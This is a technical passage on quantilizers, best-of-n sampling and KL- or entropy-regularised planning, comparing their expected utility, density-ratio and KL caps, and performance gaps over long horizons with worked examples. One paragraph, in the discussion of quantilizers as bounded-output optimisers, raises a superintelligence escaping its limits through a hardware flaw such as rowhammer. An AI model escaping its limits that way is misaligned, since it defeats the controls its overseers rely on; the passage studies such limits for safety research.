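Best-of-n sampling, a simpler method, draws n actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest utility. Jermyn describes it as a naive way to build a quantilizer, with n = 1/q. Best-of-10 obeys the 0.1-quantilizer's cap, because drawing ten times makes any action at most ten times as likely to be chosen as under the base policy. But its expected utility is lower than the quantilizer's. With normally distributed utilities, it averages 1.539 standard deviations above the base policy, compared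 with 1.755 for the quantilizer. All ten draws miss the top tenth 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and best-of-10 then takes an action that the quantilizer would never take.

The ranking changes if we hold KL divergence equal instead. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n's KL divergence from its base policy is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.40 for n = 10. Best-of-n reaches this bound when utilities vary continuously, as normal utilities do. With a finite set of actions, its divergence is lower because the same action can come up more than once among the n draws. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1.40 has q = 0.246 and an average utility of 1.28, well below that of best-of-10.

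For a given KL divergence, exponential tilting achieves the highest expected utility, and neither method matches it. This rule, which a KL-regularised planner follows, multiplies each base probability by exp(U/τ). The tilted policy maximises expected utility minus τ times the KL divergence, so no other policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher expected utility.

When utilities are normally distributed, tilting moves the bell curve up by 1/τ standard deviations without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2τ²). Setting the divergence to ln 10 gives τ = 0.466 and a gain of 2.146 standard deviations. The table compares the three methods at each level of KL divergence.

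| Method, with normal utilities | KL divergence | Largest density ratio | Gain over base, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.40 | 4.1 | 1.28 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10 | 1.54 |
| Exponential tilting, τ = 0.597 | 1.40 | No limit | 1.67 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.76 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 26 | 1.98 |
| Exponential tilting, τ = 0.466 | 2.30 | No limit | 2.15 |

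Tilting gets its extra utility from extreme plans. At τ = 0.466, the tilted policy chooses a plan more than three standard deviations above the average about 20% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the 0.1-quantilizer. A plan four standard deviations above the average becomes about 530 times as likely as under the base policy. In this example, the density ratio keeps rising with utility, so no temperature keeps it below 10 for every plan.

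The ten schedules show the same pattern, though they have no infinite tail. At the quantilizer's KL divergence of 1.48, the tilted policy averages 8.54 and the quantilizer averages 8.05. But the tilted policy makes the top schedule 16.5 times as likely as the dispatchers do. If we raise the temperature until that ratio falls to 5, the tilted policy averages only 6.68. Best-of-5 averages 7.44.

A quantilizer therefore gives up the least under a cap on the density ratio, and exponential tilting gives up the least under a cap on KL divergence. The two caps differ greatly in how well they protect against hidden costs. If the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000. A policy limited only to the same KL divergence could take it about 20% of the time, because KL divergence is an average, and making one rare action far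 more likely raises it only moderately. A KL cap is therefore a poor substitute for a density-ratio cap when the danger lies in rare actions that the planner overrates.

A designer who wants to imitate a quantilizer more closely than best-of-n does can draw a larger batch and choose at random from its top fraction. Choosing at random from the best 10 of 100 draws still stays within the tenfold cap, and with normal utilities it averages about 1.73, close to the exact quantilizer's 1.755. The designer can also estimate the cut-off from a sample and then draw from the base policy until a plan passes it, which takes about 1/q draws per decision.

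Exponential tilting usually needs more draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that draws n actions and picks one of them with a probability that rises exponentially with its utility. The paper proves that the KL divergence from the exact tilted policy to this approximation is at most log(1 + CV²/n), where CV is the standard deviation of exp(U/τ) under the base policy divided by its mean. For normal utilities at τ = 0.466, CV² is 99. This bound is still 2.39 with ten draws, and it takes roughly a thousand to bring it below 0.1.

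### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with few bits?

In the 2021 LessWrong post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, itaibn0 objects that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had mostly found this unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers fail too.

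The first half of the equivalence concerns an optimiser that can choose any plan described in n bits. Suppose the base policy gives each such plan a probability of at least q, where q is about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with this q adds up base probability from the top of its ranking, so the total reaches q no later than the plan the optimiser chooses. Every plan the quantilizer keeps is therefore at least as good as that one.

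The second half uses the link between draws and bits described earlier. In a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base policy, writing down the position of the first plan in the best fraction q usually takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a small constant. An optimiser allowed that many bits can pick this plan or a better one, so it does about as well as the quantilizer.

Choosing the best of n random plans is best-of-n sampling, so the earlier calculations show how small the constant can be. With normally distributed utilities, the optimiser needs a list of 16 plans, or 4 bits, to match a 0.1-quantilizer. That is about 0.7 bits more than log₂(1/q), which is 3.3. With exponentially distributed utilities, a list of about 1.5/q plans is enough at any small q, which is about 0.6 bits more than log₂(1/q).

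The objection is therefore largely right about performance. A 0.01-quantilizer applies less than 7 bits of selection, and anything it achieves beyond that has to come from its base policy. Each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed when sampling, so 20 bits would take about a million draws for every decision.

But this argument doesn't show that quantilizers fail, because it assumes a particular base distribution. A commenter replied that a quantilizer is only safe or clever relative to such a distribution, and asked which one the argument used. The answer was that a plan taking n bits to specify should turn up about once in 2ⁿ random strategies. That is reasonable for random computer programs, where a destructive program might be short enough to have a substantial probability, but not for human behaviour, since people would almost never write such a program.

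Another commenter illustrated this with the coffee-making robot. If human operators succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer trained on their behaviour does better than they do. It can be described as a human imitator whose random seed is supplied by a superintelligence that can output only 2 bits. The superintelligence can choose among four things a human might have done, but it can't write its own plan. If the four candidates are independent draws from the imitator, no action becomes more than four times as likely as under the imitator alone, and Taylor's limit on hidden costs still holds.

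The commenter added that the two descriptions suggest different internal workings, and perhaps different chances that the system would escape its limits through a hardware weakness such as rowhammer, where repeatedly accessing one row of memory changes data in a neighbouring row. A superintelligence confined to 2 bits still searches for the best result it can get, and the limit holds only if those 2 bits are its only effect on the world. A quantilizer that samples human actions and ranks them with a simple scoring rule may not do this kind of search.

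## How far from optimal is an entropy- or KL-regularised plan?

A KL-regularised planner gives up at most the temperature τ times the KL divergence of an optimal policy from the base policy, summed over the task, in expected performance. This bound falls in proportion to τ. As τ falls, the actual loss eventually falls much faster, because the planner hardly ever chooses a wrong action once τ is small compared with the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

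### The soft Bellman equation

When a task has many decisions, the planner maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ · KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ b(·|sₜ)) ],

where b is the base policy. The solution, in the form that Liu uses, satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

π(a|s) = b(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

The top two lines are the soft Bellman equation. A greedy planner's equation has the same top line, but its V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft version replaces that maximum with a log-sum-exp, which takes the exponential of each action's value, averages these using the base policy's probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the result. The last line is the exponential rule for a single decision, with long-run value in place of utility.

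A planner can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the top two lines. Each pass is called a backup. For the electric van at γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, with the coin toss as the base policy, suppose V starts at 0 everywhere. In the first backup, delivering is worth 1 and topping up is worth 0, so the charged state's value becomes log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁰) ≈ 0.62. The flat state's value stays at 0.

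The next backup goes as follows:

1. Delivering earns 1 and leaves the van charged with probability 0.9, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.62 = 1.50.
2. Topping up earns nothing and keeps the van charged, so its value is 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.56.
3. The exponentials of these values are 4.49 and 1.75, and their average under the coin toss is 3.12.
4. The logarithm of 3.12 is 1.14, which is the new value of the charged state.

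Each backup shrinks the remaining error by at least a tenth, and the value settles at 5.82. The planner then delivers with probability 0.72. The table gives the result at four temperatures, starting from the charged state. The best possible return is 9.17.

| τ | Probability of delivering | Soft value V | Return without the penalty | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 5.82 | 6.77 | 2.41 |
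| 0.5 | 0.868 | 6.65 | 8.05 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.990 | 7.92 | 9.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 0.0008 |

The return approaches 9.17 much faster than the soft value does. At τ = 0.1 the planner loses almost no reward, but its soft value is still 0.64 short because it includes the penalty for departing from the coin toss. The soft value is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a planner gives up.

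### Backups that look similar but behave differently

Some algorithms replace the log-sum-exp with a Boltzmann-weighted average. They choose actions with the same exponential probabilities, but back up the plain average of Q under those probabilities. The two are linked by

log-sum-exp = Boltzmann average − τ · KL(π ‖ b).

In the van's first backup, subtracting the KL divergence of 0.11 from the Boltzmann average of 0.73 gives the 0.62 found above, so the Boltzmann average leaves out the penalty. It also approaches the maximum faster than the log-sum-exp does as τ falls, as *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports. For two actions worth 1 and 0 at τ = 0.1, the Boltzmann average is within 0.00005 of the maximum, while the log-sum-exp with a coin-toss base is 0.07 below it.

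But the Boltzmann average can make repeated backups unstable. If every action value changes by at most 0.1, the maximum and the log-sum-exp also change by at most 0.1. With either of these, discounting shrinks the error at each backup, which guarantees a single solution. The Boltzmann average can change by more than 0.1. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 0 at τ = 1, and their values change to 2.1 and −0.1. The average rises by 0.119, because the better action both gains value and gets more probability. With γ = 0.98, discounting only reduces this to 0.117, so the error has still grown. The log-sum-exp rises by only 0.078 before discounting.

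Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, built a task with two states and two actions where the Boltzmann backup has two solutions at γ = 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, moved back and forth between them and never settled. The log-sum-exp backup with a uniform base, which they call mellowmax, had one solution, and repeated backups converged on it quickly. The guarantees in the rest of this section apply to planners that use the log-sum-exp.

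A different mistake is to soften over chance as well as over actions. The soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over next states. Liu notes that using a log-sum-exp there makes the planner risk-seeking, because it treats lucky outcomes partly as though it could choose them. At τ = 1, such a planner values a 1% chance of 10 at 5.4 and would prefer that gamble to a guaranteed 5, although the gamble's expected value is 0.1. The number of samples needed to learn this risk-seeking solution can also grow exponentially with the horizon divided by τ.

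### A bound proportional to the temperature

The general bound needs only the definition of the softened planner. Let R(π) be a policy's return without the penalty, D(π, b) its KL divergence from the base policy over the whole task, π* an optimal policy and π_τ the softened planner's policy. Müller and Cayci give this short proof:

R(π*) − τD(π*, b) ≤ R(π_τ) − τD(π_τ, b), because π_τ maximises the penalised return;

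R(π_τ) − τD(π_τ, b) ≤ R(π_τ), because KL divergence is never negative;

therefore R(π*) − R(π_τ) ≤ τD(π*, b).

The proof doesn't use the structure of the task, and any other nonnegative penalty would give a bound of the same form. If several policies are optimal, the bound holds for the one closest to the base policy. A planner with 100 optimal actions out of 1,000 therefore has a bound of τ log 10, not τ log 1,000.

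Keeping the term that the second line drops gives a tighter bound. For the ten delivery schedules at τ = 1, the KL divergence from the dispatchers' habits is 3.91 for the greedy choice and 1.68 for the softened planner. The simple bound is therefore 3.91 and the tighter one is 3.91 − 1.68 = 2.23, while the actual gap is 1.26.

With a uniform base policy, an optimal policy that always picks one action has a KL divergence of log|A| at each decision, where |A| is the number of actions. This gives the most familiar form of the bound, which differs by a factor of 1−γ depending on how a paper scales returns:

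| How the paper measures return | Bound with a uniform base policy |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum multiplied by 1−γ, as Müller and Cayci do | τ log\|A\| |
| Plain discounted sum, as Liu does | τ log\|A\| / (1−γ) |

On the plain scale, the bound therefore grows with the horizon. For the van at τ = 1, it is 6.93. The tighter bound τD(π*, b) is 6.36, because the van has only one action when flat and incurs no penalty there. The actual gap is 2.41. At τ = 0.1, the tighter bound falls to 0.64, but the actual gap is 0.0008, nearly 800 times smaller than that bound.

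An entropy bonus leads to the same bound. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019) show in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* that the entropy-regularised value differs from the ordinary one by at most τ log|A|/(1−γ). It is higher than the ordinary value because the planner counts its randomness as a reward, whereas a KL penalty makes the value lower.

### Why the gap eventually shrinks exponentially

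Müller and Cayci prove that, at low temperatures, the performance gap shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), apart from factors that are powers of τ. Their Δ is

Δ = −(1/(1−γ)) · max { A*(s, a) : A*(s, a) ≠ 0 }.

Here A*(s, a) is the advantage of action a under an optimal policy, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The maximum is the advantage of the mistake that loses the least return, anywhere in the task. Müller and Cayci scale returns by 1−γ, so dividing by 1−γ converts Δ back to unscaled returns and makes it the smallest nonzero action gap. For the van, Δ is 0.92, the loss from topping up once when it should deliver.

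The argument follows one action's probability as the temperature falls. Write t for 1/τ, so that cooling the planner means increasing t. In a single decision, the policy is proportional to b(a)exp(tU(a)), and the logarithm of an action's probability rises at a rate equal to its utility minus the policy's average utility. This difference is the action's advantage. Müller and Cayci show that the same rule holds over many decisions:

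dπ_t(a|s)/dt = π_t(a|s) · A(s, a),

where A is the plain-scale advantage under the current policy π_t, without any penalty. To prove this, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the expected reward a linear function. The softened solutions then trace a path of steepest ascent on the unpenalised reward, with distances between policies measured in a way that matches the KL penalty.

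The bound proportional to τ now helps to prove the stronger result. It implies that π_t's advantages are within c/t of the optimal ones, where c is the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the base, added up over the task on the plain scale. A suboptimal action has an optimal advantage of −Δ or lower, so the logarithm of its probability falls at a rate of at least Δ − c/t. Adding this up from t = 1 shows that the probability shrinks at least as fast as

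exp(−Δ(t − 1) + c log t).

The planner loses reward only when it takes suboptimal actions, so its performance gap shrinks at the same rate. With returns scaled by 1−γ and rewards no larger than 1 in size, the upper bound for τ ≤ 1 is

gap ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · τ^(−c) · exp(−Δ(1/τ − 1)).

Reversing the inequalities gives a lower bound with the same exponent, Δ/τ, but a different power of τ, so no further analysis can improve the exponent. But the result depends on the penalty. When Müller and Cayci replace the KL divergence with a logarithmic barrier, which penalises very small probabilities more heavily, the gap falls only roughly in proportion to τ.

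Natural policy gradient, a common way of improving a policy step by step, follows the same path when its steps are very small, even without a KL penalty. Stopping it at time t gives the same policy as solving the softened problem at τ = 1/t. A planner that repeatedly adopts its latest policy as its new base therefore gets greedier over time. In a single decision, two rounds at τ = 1 multiply the original base probabilities by exp(2U), as one round at τ = 0.5 would. A fixed penalty limits how far the planner moves from its original base policy only if that base also stays fixed.

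The proportional bound is still useful at moderate temperatures, where the exponential bound's factor of τ^(−c) can be enormous. For the van, c is 6.36, and at τ = 0.1 the exponential bound on the gap is about 12,000, even though the best possible return is below 1. The exponential bound becomes tighter than the proportional one only when τ falls below about 0.03, although the van's actual gap is already tiny at 0.1.

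Müller and Cayci also point out that a designer usually cannot know Δ without solving the task. The τ log|A| bound needs only the number of actions. It is more useful when choosing a temperature in advance, or when some action gaps are so small that no practical τ is small compared with them.

### One good action among a thousand

A single decision shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose one action is worth 1, the other 999 are worth 0, and the base policy is uniform. The softened planner gives the good action a weight of exp(1/τ) and each of the others a weight of 1, so its expected loss is

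loss = 999 / (999 + exp(1/τ)).

| τ | Loss | Bound, τ log 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.69 |
| 0.12 | 0.194 | 0.83 |
| 0.145 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.871 | 1.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.973 | 2.07 |

Doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the loss from 4% to 87% of the best possible return. The loss reaches 50% at τ = 1/ln 1,000 (about 0.145), where the good action has the same weight as all the others combined.

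The planner's own objective explains the location. Always choosing the good action has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9, from the uniform base. The penalty is then 6.9τ and the reward is 1, so the good action pays for itself only if τ is below 0.145. If the planner chooses the good action with probability p, its objective is almost exactly

p(1 − τ ln 1,000) + τH(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term favours p = 1 below the critical temperature and p = 0 above it. The second favours a mixture, but it can never exceed τ ln 2, which is about 0.1 at the critical temperature. It rounds off the switch without removing it.

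More actions make the switch sharper. With 1,000 actions, roughly halving the temperature τ, from 0.212 to 0.110, cuts the loss from 90% to 10%. With a million actions, lowering τ from 0.086 to 0.062 has the same effect. An experimenter who tests only a few temperatures could easily miss the switch and conclude that softening causes almost no loss, or almost total loss.

The transition is sharp because no action has a utility between those of the best action and the worthless ones. If the thousand utilities are instead evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the loss is close to τ, at 0.099 for τ = 0.1 and 0.193 for τ = 0.2. The problem with one good action has a lower loss at τ = 0.1 but a much higher one at τ = 0.2. With even spacing, the smallest gap between actions is about 0.001, so the loss doesn't begin to fall exponentially until τ is about that small.

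If this decision comes at the end of a longer task, its soft value also affects the planner's earlier choices. At τ = 0.1 the planner expects to earn 0.957 from the decision, but the KL penalty lowers the decision's soft value to 0.31. Given an earlier choice between reaching this decision and taking a guaranteed reward of 0.5, the planner would usually take the 0.5, even though reaching the decision would earn it more on average.

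### When the base policy rarely takes the best action

The result for a thousand actions also applies to a base policy that makes the right choice once in 1,000 attempts. If the base policy chooses the only good action with probability p, and that action is worth 1 more than the rest, the critical temperature at which the planner finds it is about 1/ln(1/p). This is 0.145 for a one-in-a-thousand action and 0.072 for one in a million, so making the action a thousand times rarer only halves the critical temperature. For a one-in-a-trillion action, it is 0.036.

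A quantilizer's performance is far more sensitive than a KL-regularised planner's to how rarely the base policy succeeds. If the base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds once in 10,000, while a KL-regularised planner at τ = 0.05 succeeds 99.8% of the time. The planner does this by making the successful action almost a million times as likely as it is under the base policy. It would raise the probability of an equally rare action just as much if it wrongly rated that action as the best.

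If the base policy gives the best action no probability, the bound τD(π*, b) is infinite and the planner never takes that action at any positive temperature. Müller and Cayci rule this out by assuming a base policy that gives every action some probability. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and prove that, as the temperature falls to zero, the softened values converge to the best values attainable within the base policy's support, which may be lower than the true optimum.

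Their example has a single state, and the actions are all the numbers between 0 and 1. The action 1/2 earns 1 and every other action earns 0. A uniform base policy has zero probability of picking exactly 1/2, so the softened planner earns 0 at every temperature, although the best possible return is 1. Such cases are unusual when rewards vary smoothly, because actions close to the best one are then nearly as good. With a finite set of actions, a designer can forbid an action by giving it a base probability of zero, whereas a base probability of one in a billion only penalises choosing it.

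The base policy also affects the choice between equally good plans. Suppose depot A has one route, worth 10, and depot B has eight routes, one worth 10 and the others worth nothing. With a uniform base policy at each choice, taking the good route from depot B adds a penalty of τ log 8. As τ falls to zero, the planner goes to depot A 8/9 of the time, even though both depots allow an optimal plan. Jhaveri and colleagues propose calculating the values at a much lower temperature than the one used to choose actions. The penalty then has almost no effect on the choice, and the planner goes to each depot about half the time. Both methods reach the optimal return in the limit, but the second keeps more variety among optimal plans.

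### What softness saves in planning effort

Softening can greatly reduce the number of simulated steps needed to estimate the value of a state. Grill and colleagues consider a planner with a simulator that returns a random reward and next state for any action it tries. The planner must estimate the value of its current state to within ε in as few simulated steps as possible, and the number of possible states may be infinite.

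Sparse sampling, an established method for the unregularised problem, builds a tree of possible futures. Each estimate needs about 1/ε² samples, and each sample leads to a state whose value must be estimated the same way, to a depth of about log(1/ε). The total number of simulator calls is about (1/ε) raised to a power of order log(1/ε), which grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

Grill and colleagues' algorithm, SmoothCruiser, needs only about 1/ε⁴ calls, ignoring logarithmic factors. It relies on the log-sum-exp being smooth:

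1. It estimates every action's value roughly, to within about √ε.
2. It replaces the log-sum-exp with a straight-line approximation around those estimates. The error from doing this is proportional to the square of the error in the estimates, so it is only about ε.
3. The slopes of this approximation are the softened policy's probabilities. The algorithm draws one action from them and follows only that action with high precision.

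The rough estimates need about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². The next level down needs 1/ε^(1/2), the one after that 1/ε^(1/4), and the product of all these factors stays below 1/ε². The linear approximation fails for a greedy planner because a maximum has a corner wherever two actions are tied.

This saving has severe limits. The algorithm estimates the softened value, which can differ from the ordinary one by τ log|A|/(1−γ). The fast procedure starts only when ε is below τ(1−√γ)/|A|. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, that threshold is 0.005, while the softened values can reach 33. If a planner lowers τ until the softened value is guaranteed to be within ε of the ordinary one, the threshold falls below ε and the fast procedure never starts. Liu's result on learning from samples has the same limitation.

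The constants are also very large. In the same example, the algorithm's formula requires more than two billion simulated steps per action at the top level alone, even for an accuracy of 1. Grill and colleagues call SmoothCruiser impractical in most situations and present it mainly as a way to understand why regularisation helps.

Their claim that no algorithm guarantees polynomial complexity for the unregularised problem is also out of date. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) cites a newer method that achieves polynomial complexity without regularisation when there are finitely many actions. Its complexity still depends on the number of actions and becomes infinite when actions are continuous.

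Softening has a clearer advantage with continuous actions. A planner has to search all the actions to find a maximum, but it can estimate a log-sum-exp by sampling actions from the base policy, because a log-sum-exp is the logarithm of an average. Meunier and colleagues use this in an algorithm whose expected computation is polynomial in 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. It combines many rough estimates, which take little computation, with a few precise ones that take more. In their experiments, the version with the polynomial guarantee sometimes became numerically unstable as the number of iterations grew. A simpler version stayed stable, but its computation grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

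If the planner knows the model exactly, softening may not save any computation. Müller and Cayci compare natural policy gradient with and without regularisation after k steps of size η. With the best choice of τ, their bound on the regularised method's performance gap shrinks like exp(−√(Δηk/2)). Without regularisation, the gap shrinks like exp(−Δηk), again ignoring powers of k. When Δηk is 50, these factors are about 0.007 and 2 × 10⁻²².

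## How does the gap grow with the planning horizon?

A softened or bounded planner has more chances to lose reward on longer tasks, so its performance gap usually grows with the number of steps. How fast the gap grows depends on whether the planner's limit applies to each step or to the whole plan. If a quantilizer has one fixed limit for the whole plan, its gain over its base policy grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so its share of the available gain shrinks towards zero. A separate limit at each step can keep that share constant at any length, but the quantilizer may then make some plans astronomically more likely than the base policy does.

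### One limit for the whole plan

Suppose a plan consists of T choices, which the base policy makes independently. Under this policy, the utility of each choice is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the plan's utility is the sum of these utilities. A greedy planner gets T and the base policy averages T/2, so the available gain is T/2.

A 0.1-quantilizer that treats whole plans as its actions samples from the best tenth of them. When T is 1, it averages 0.95 and gets 90% of the available gain. For long plans, the gain follows from the spread of the totals:

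1. The utility of each choice has a variance of 1/12. The variances of independent choices add up, so the total has a standard deviation of √(T/12).
2. By the central limit theorem, the total is close to normally distributed when T is large.
3. The best tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the quantilizer gains about 1.755 × √(T/12), or 0.507√T.
4. Dividing by T/2 gives a share of about 1.01/√T.

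The performance gap is T/2 − 0.507√T, which grows almost in proportion to T. The figures in the table are calculations from these assumptions, not experimental results. The last column is for a planner that can choose any policy whose total KL divergence from the base policy is at most 2.30, the same as the quantilizer's.

| Choices, T | Base average | Whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer | Greedy | Quantilizer's share of available gain | Share with a total KL limit of 2.30 |
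|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 100 | 50 | 55.1 | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,051 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

In a random plan with 100 choices, good and bad choices mostly cancel out, so even the best tenth of plans are only slightly better than average. Lowering q helps little, since a quantilizer that keeps only the best millionth of these plans still gets just 28% of the available gain. To get 90%, it would have to keep only about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ of the base policy's probability.

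A fixed limit on total KL divergence leads to the same square root. As with a single decision, exponential tilting gives the highest expected utility for a given KL divergence. Here it tilts every choice equally, so a total limit of K allows a divergence of K/T per choice. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(tU), with t small, raises a choice's average utility by tσ² and creates a KL divergence of t²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the utility. Setting the divergence to K/T gives a gain of σ√(2K/T) per choice, which adds up to σ√(2KT) over T choices, or √(KT/6) with these utilities.

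The square root depends on the choices being independent. If a single decision at the start fixed the utility of every later step, the total would be T times one random utility, and the quantilizer would get 90% for a plan of any length. A base policy copied from people probably falls between these two cases. Some dispatchers are better than others all year, and a whole-plan quantilizer can favour their plans. But it gains little from the day-to-day luck of any one dispatcher.

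### A separate limit at each step

A planner that quantilizes each of the T choices separately, again with q = 0.1, averages 0.95 per choice, so it earns 95 when T is 100 and 9,500 when T is 10,000. Its share stays at 90%. But each choice is ten times as likely as under the base policy, so each complete plan is 10ᵀ times as likely. With 100 choices, a whole-plan quantilizer could earn the same 95 with a cap of about 4 × 10⁸⁷, far below 10¹⁰⁰, though neither cap gives useful protection.

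How much the large ratio matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a disaster happens only if the planner makes ten particular choices in a row, and the base policy makes each of them a tenth of the time. The base policy then causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts, and a whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in a billion. If each of those choices makes up the top tenth by utility at its step, a planner that quantilizes each step causes the disaster every time.

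Harms that add up from day to day are much less of a problem. If the dispatchers cause one accident in 10,000 days and each accident depends only on that day's schedule, they cause 0.01 accidents on average in 100 days. A planner that quantilizes each day's schedule at q = 0.1 causes at most 0.1 on average, because the tenfold limit applies to each day and therefore to the total. MIRI mentions Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. These examples show how that can happen, either because the planner gains very little or because it loses its protection against harms that take several steps.

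KL-regularised planners usually follow the per-step pattern, even though their penalty can be written as a penalty on whole plans. Zhao and colleagues subtract a KL penalty at each step. A plan's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the logarithms add. The penalties therefore sum to τ times the KL divergence between the planner's plans and the base policy's. The environment's randomness cancels out because it is the same for both policies. But a fixed τ weights the KL divergence without limiting its total. In the example with uniform utilities, a planner at τ = 0.05 averages 0.95 per choice at any T, while its total KL divergence grows as 2.0T. With 100 choices the total is 200, compared with the limit of 2.30 in the table.

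### When every step must succeed

Many tasks yield no reward unless every step succeeds. Suppose the base policy succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and the planner can tell which plans will succeed. The base policy then completes a T-step plan with probability 0.9ᵀ. The whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer succeeds with probability min(1, 0.9ᵀ/0.1), by the rule for rare success in a single decision.

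| Steps | Base policy succeeds | Whole-plan 0.1-quantilizer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 100% |
| 21 | 11% | 100% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.027% |

The quantilizer succeeds every time until 0.9ᵀ falls below 0.1, which happens at about 22 steps. After that, it is ten times as likely to succeed as the base policy, and both success rates fall by 10% with each extra step. An evaluation using only tasks of up to 20 steps would show no performance gap and no sign of the later decline.

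Making q ten times smaller adds only another 22 steps, so a 0.01-quantilizer begins to fail at about 44 steps. Improving the base policy helps much more. If the base policy succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the 0.1-quantilizer always succeeds for about 229 steps. If that probability is 0.5, the 0.1-quantilizer begins to fail at the fourth step.

The density ratio needed for full success is much smaller here than in the example with uniform utilities. At each step, the planner only has to exclude the worst tenth of the base policy's choices, which makes the rest 1/0.9 times as likely. Over 100 steps this multiplies to about 38,000, compared with 10⁸⁷ in the earlier example. A ratio of 38,000 would still allow a planner to make a one-in-a-million disaster happen almost 4% of the time.

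These calculations assume that failures come from the base policy's choices. If one step in ten fails by chance whatever the planner does, a greedy planner succeeds no more often than the quantilizer, so the performance gap is zero.

### A softened planner on a long chain

The performance of an entropy- or KL-regularised planner can also collapse when the reward comes only at the end. Consider a chain of H steps with two actions at each step, a uniform base policy and no discounting. Exactly one of the 2ᴴ possible sequences earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn nothing. The softened planner multiplies the probability of the correct sequence by exp(1/τ), so it succeeds with probability

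exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + 2ᴴ − 1).

At τ = 0.1, exp(1/τ) is about 22,000. There are 1,023 wrong sequences when H is 10, but more than a million when H is 20. The table gives the calculated success rates and the temperature the planner would need to succeed 90% of the time.

| Steps, H | Success at τ = 0.1 | τ needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.6% | 0.110 |
| 15 | 40.2% | 0.079 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.062 |
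| 30 | 0.002% | 0.043 |

The planner goes wrong early in the chain, where the soft Bellman equation gives the correct path almost no value. At the last step of that path, the planner compares rewards of 1 and 0 and chooses correctly 99.995% of the time. But the value passed back to the step before is only 0.93, because choosing one action out of two carries a penalty of τ log 2, or about 0.07. Each earlier step subtracts about the same amount until the value is close to zero. At the start of the 20-step chain, the correct path has a soft value of 0.002, and the planner takes the right first action 51% of the time. It rarely gets close enough to the end to finish the task reliably.

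With |A| actions at each step, there are |A|ᴴ sequences, and the planner succeeds half the time when exp(1/τ) is about |A|ᴴ. Taking logarithms gives a critical temperature of

τ = 1/(H log|A|).

The temperature therefore has to fall roughly as 1/H to keep the same success rate as the chain gets longer. The same switch occurs in the single decision with one good action among a thousand, but here each added step multiplies the number of bad alternatives. At the critical temperature, the general upper bound on the gap, τH log|A|, equals 1, and the actual gap is one half. So the factor of H in the bound reflects a real loss on some tasks, even though the bound is very loose on others.

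A competent base policy again makes a large difference. If the policy takes the right action at each step with probability 0.9, the critical temperature becomes 1/(H log(1/0.9)), or about 9.5/H. At τ = 0.1, the planner then succeeds 37% of the time on a chain of 100 steps. With a uniform base policy, it would succeed on the same chain with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The result is very different if each correct action earns an immediate reward of 1 and the steps don't affect each other. At τ = 0.1, the planner chooses correctly 99.995% of the time at every step, so over 20 steps it loses about 0.001 of a possible 20. The gap still grows in proportion to H, but so does the available gain, and the planner's share of that gain stays at 99.99%.

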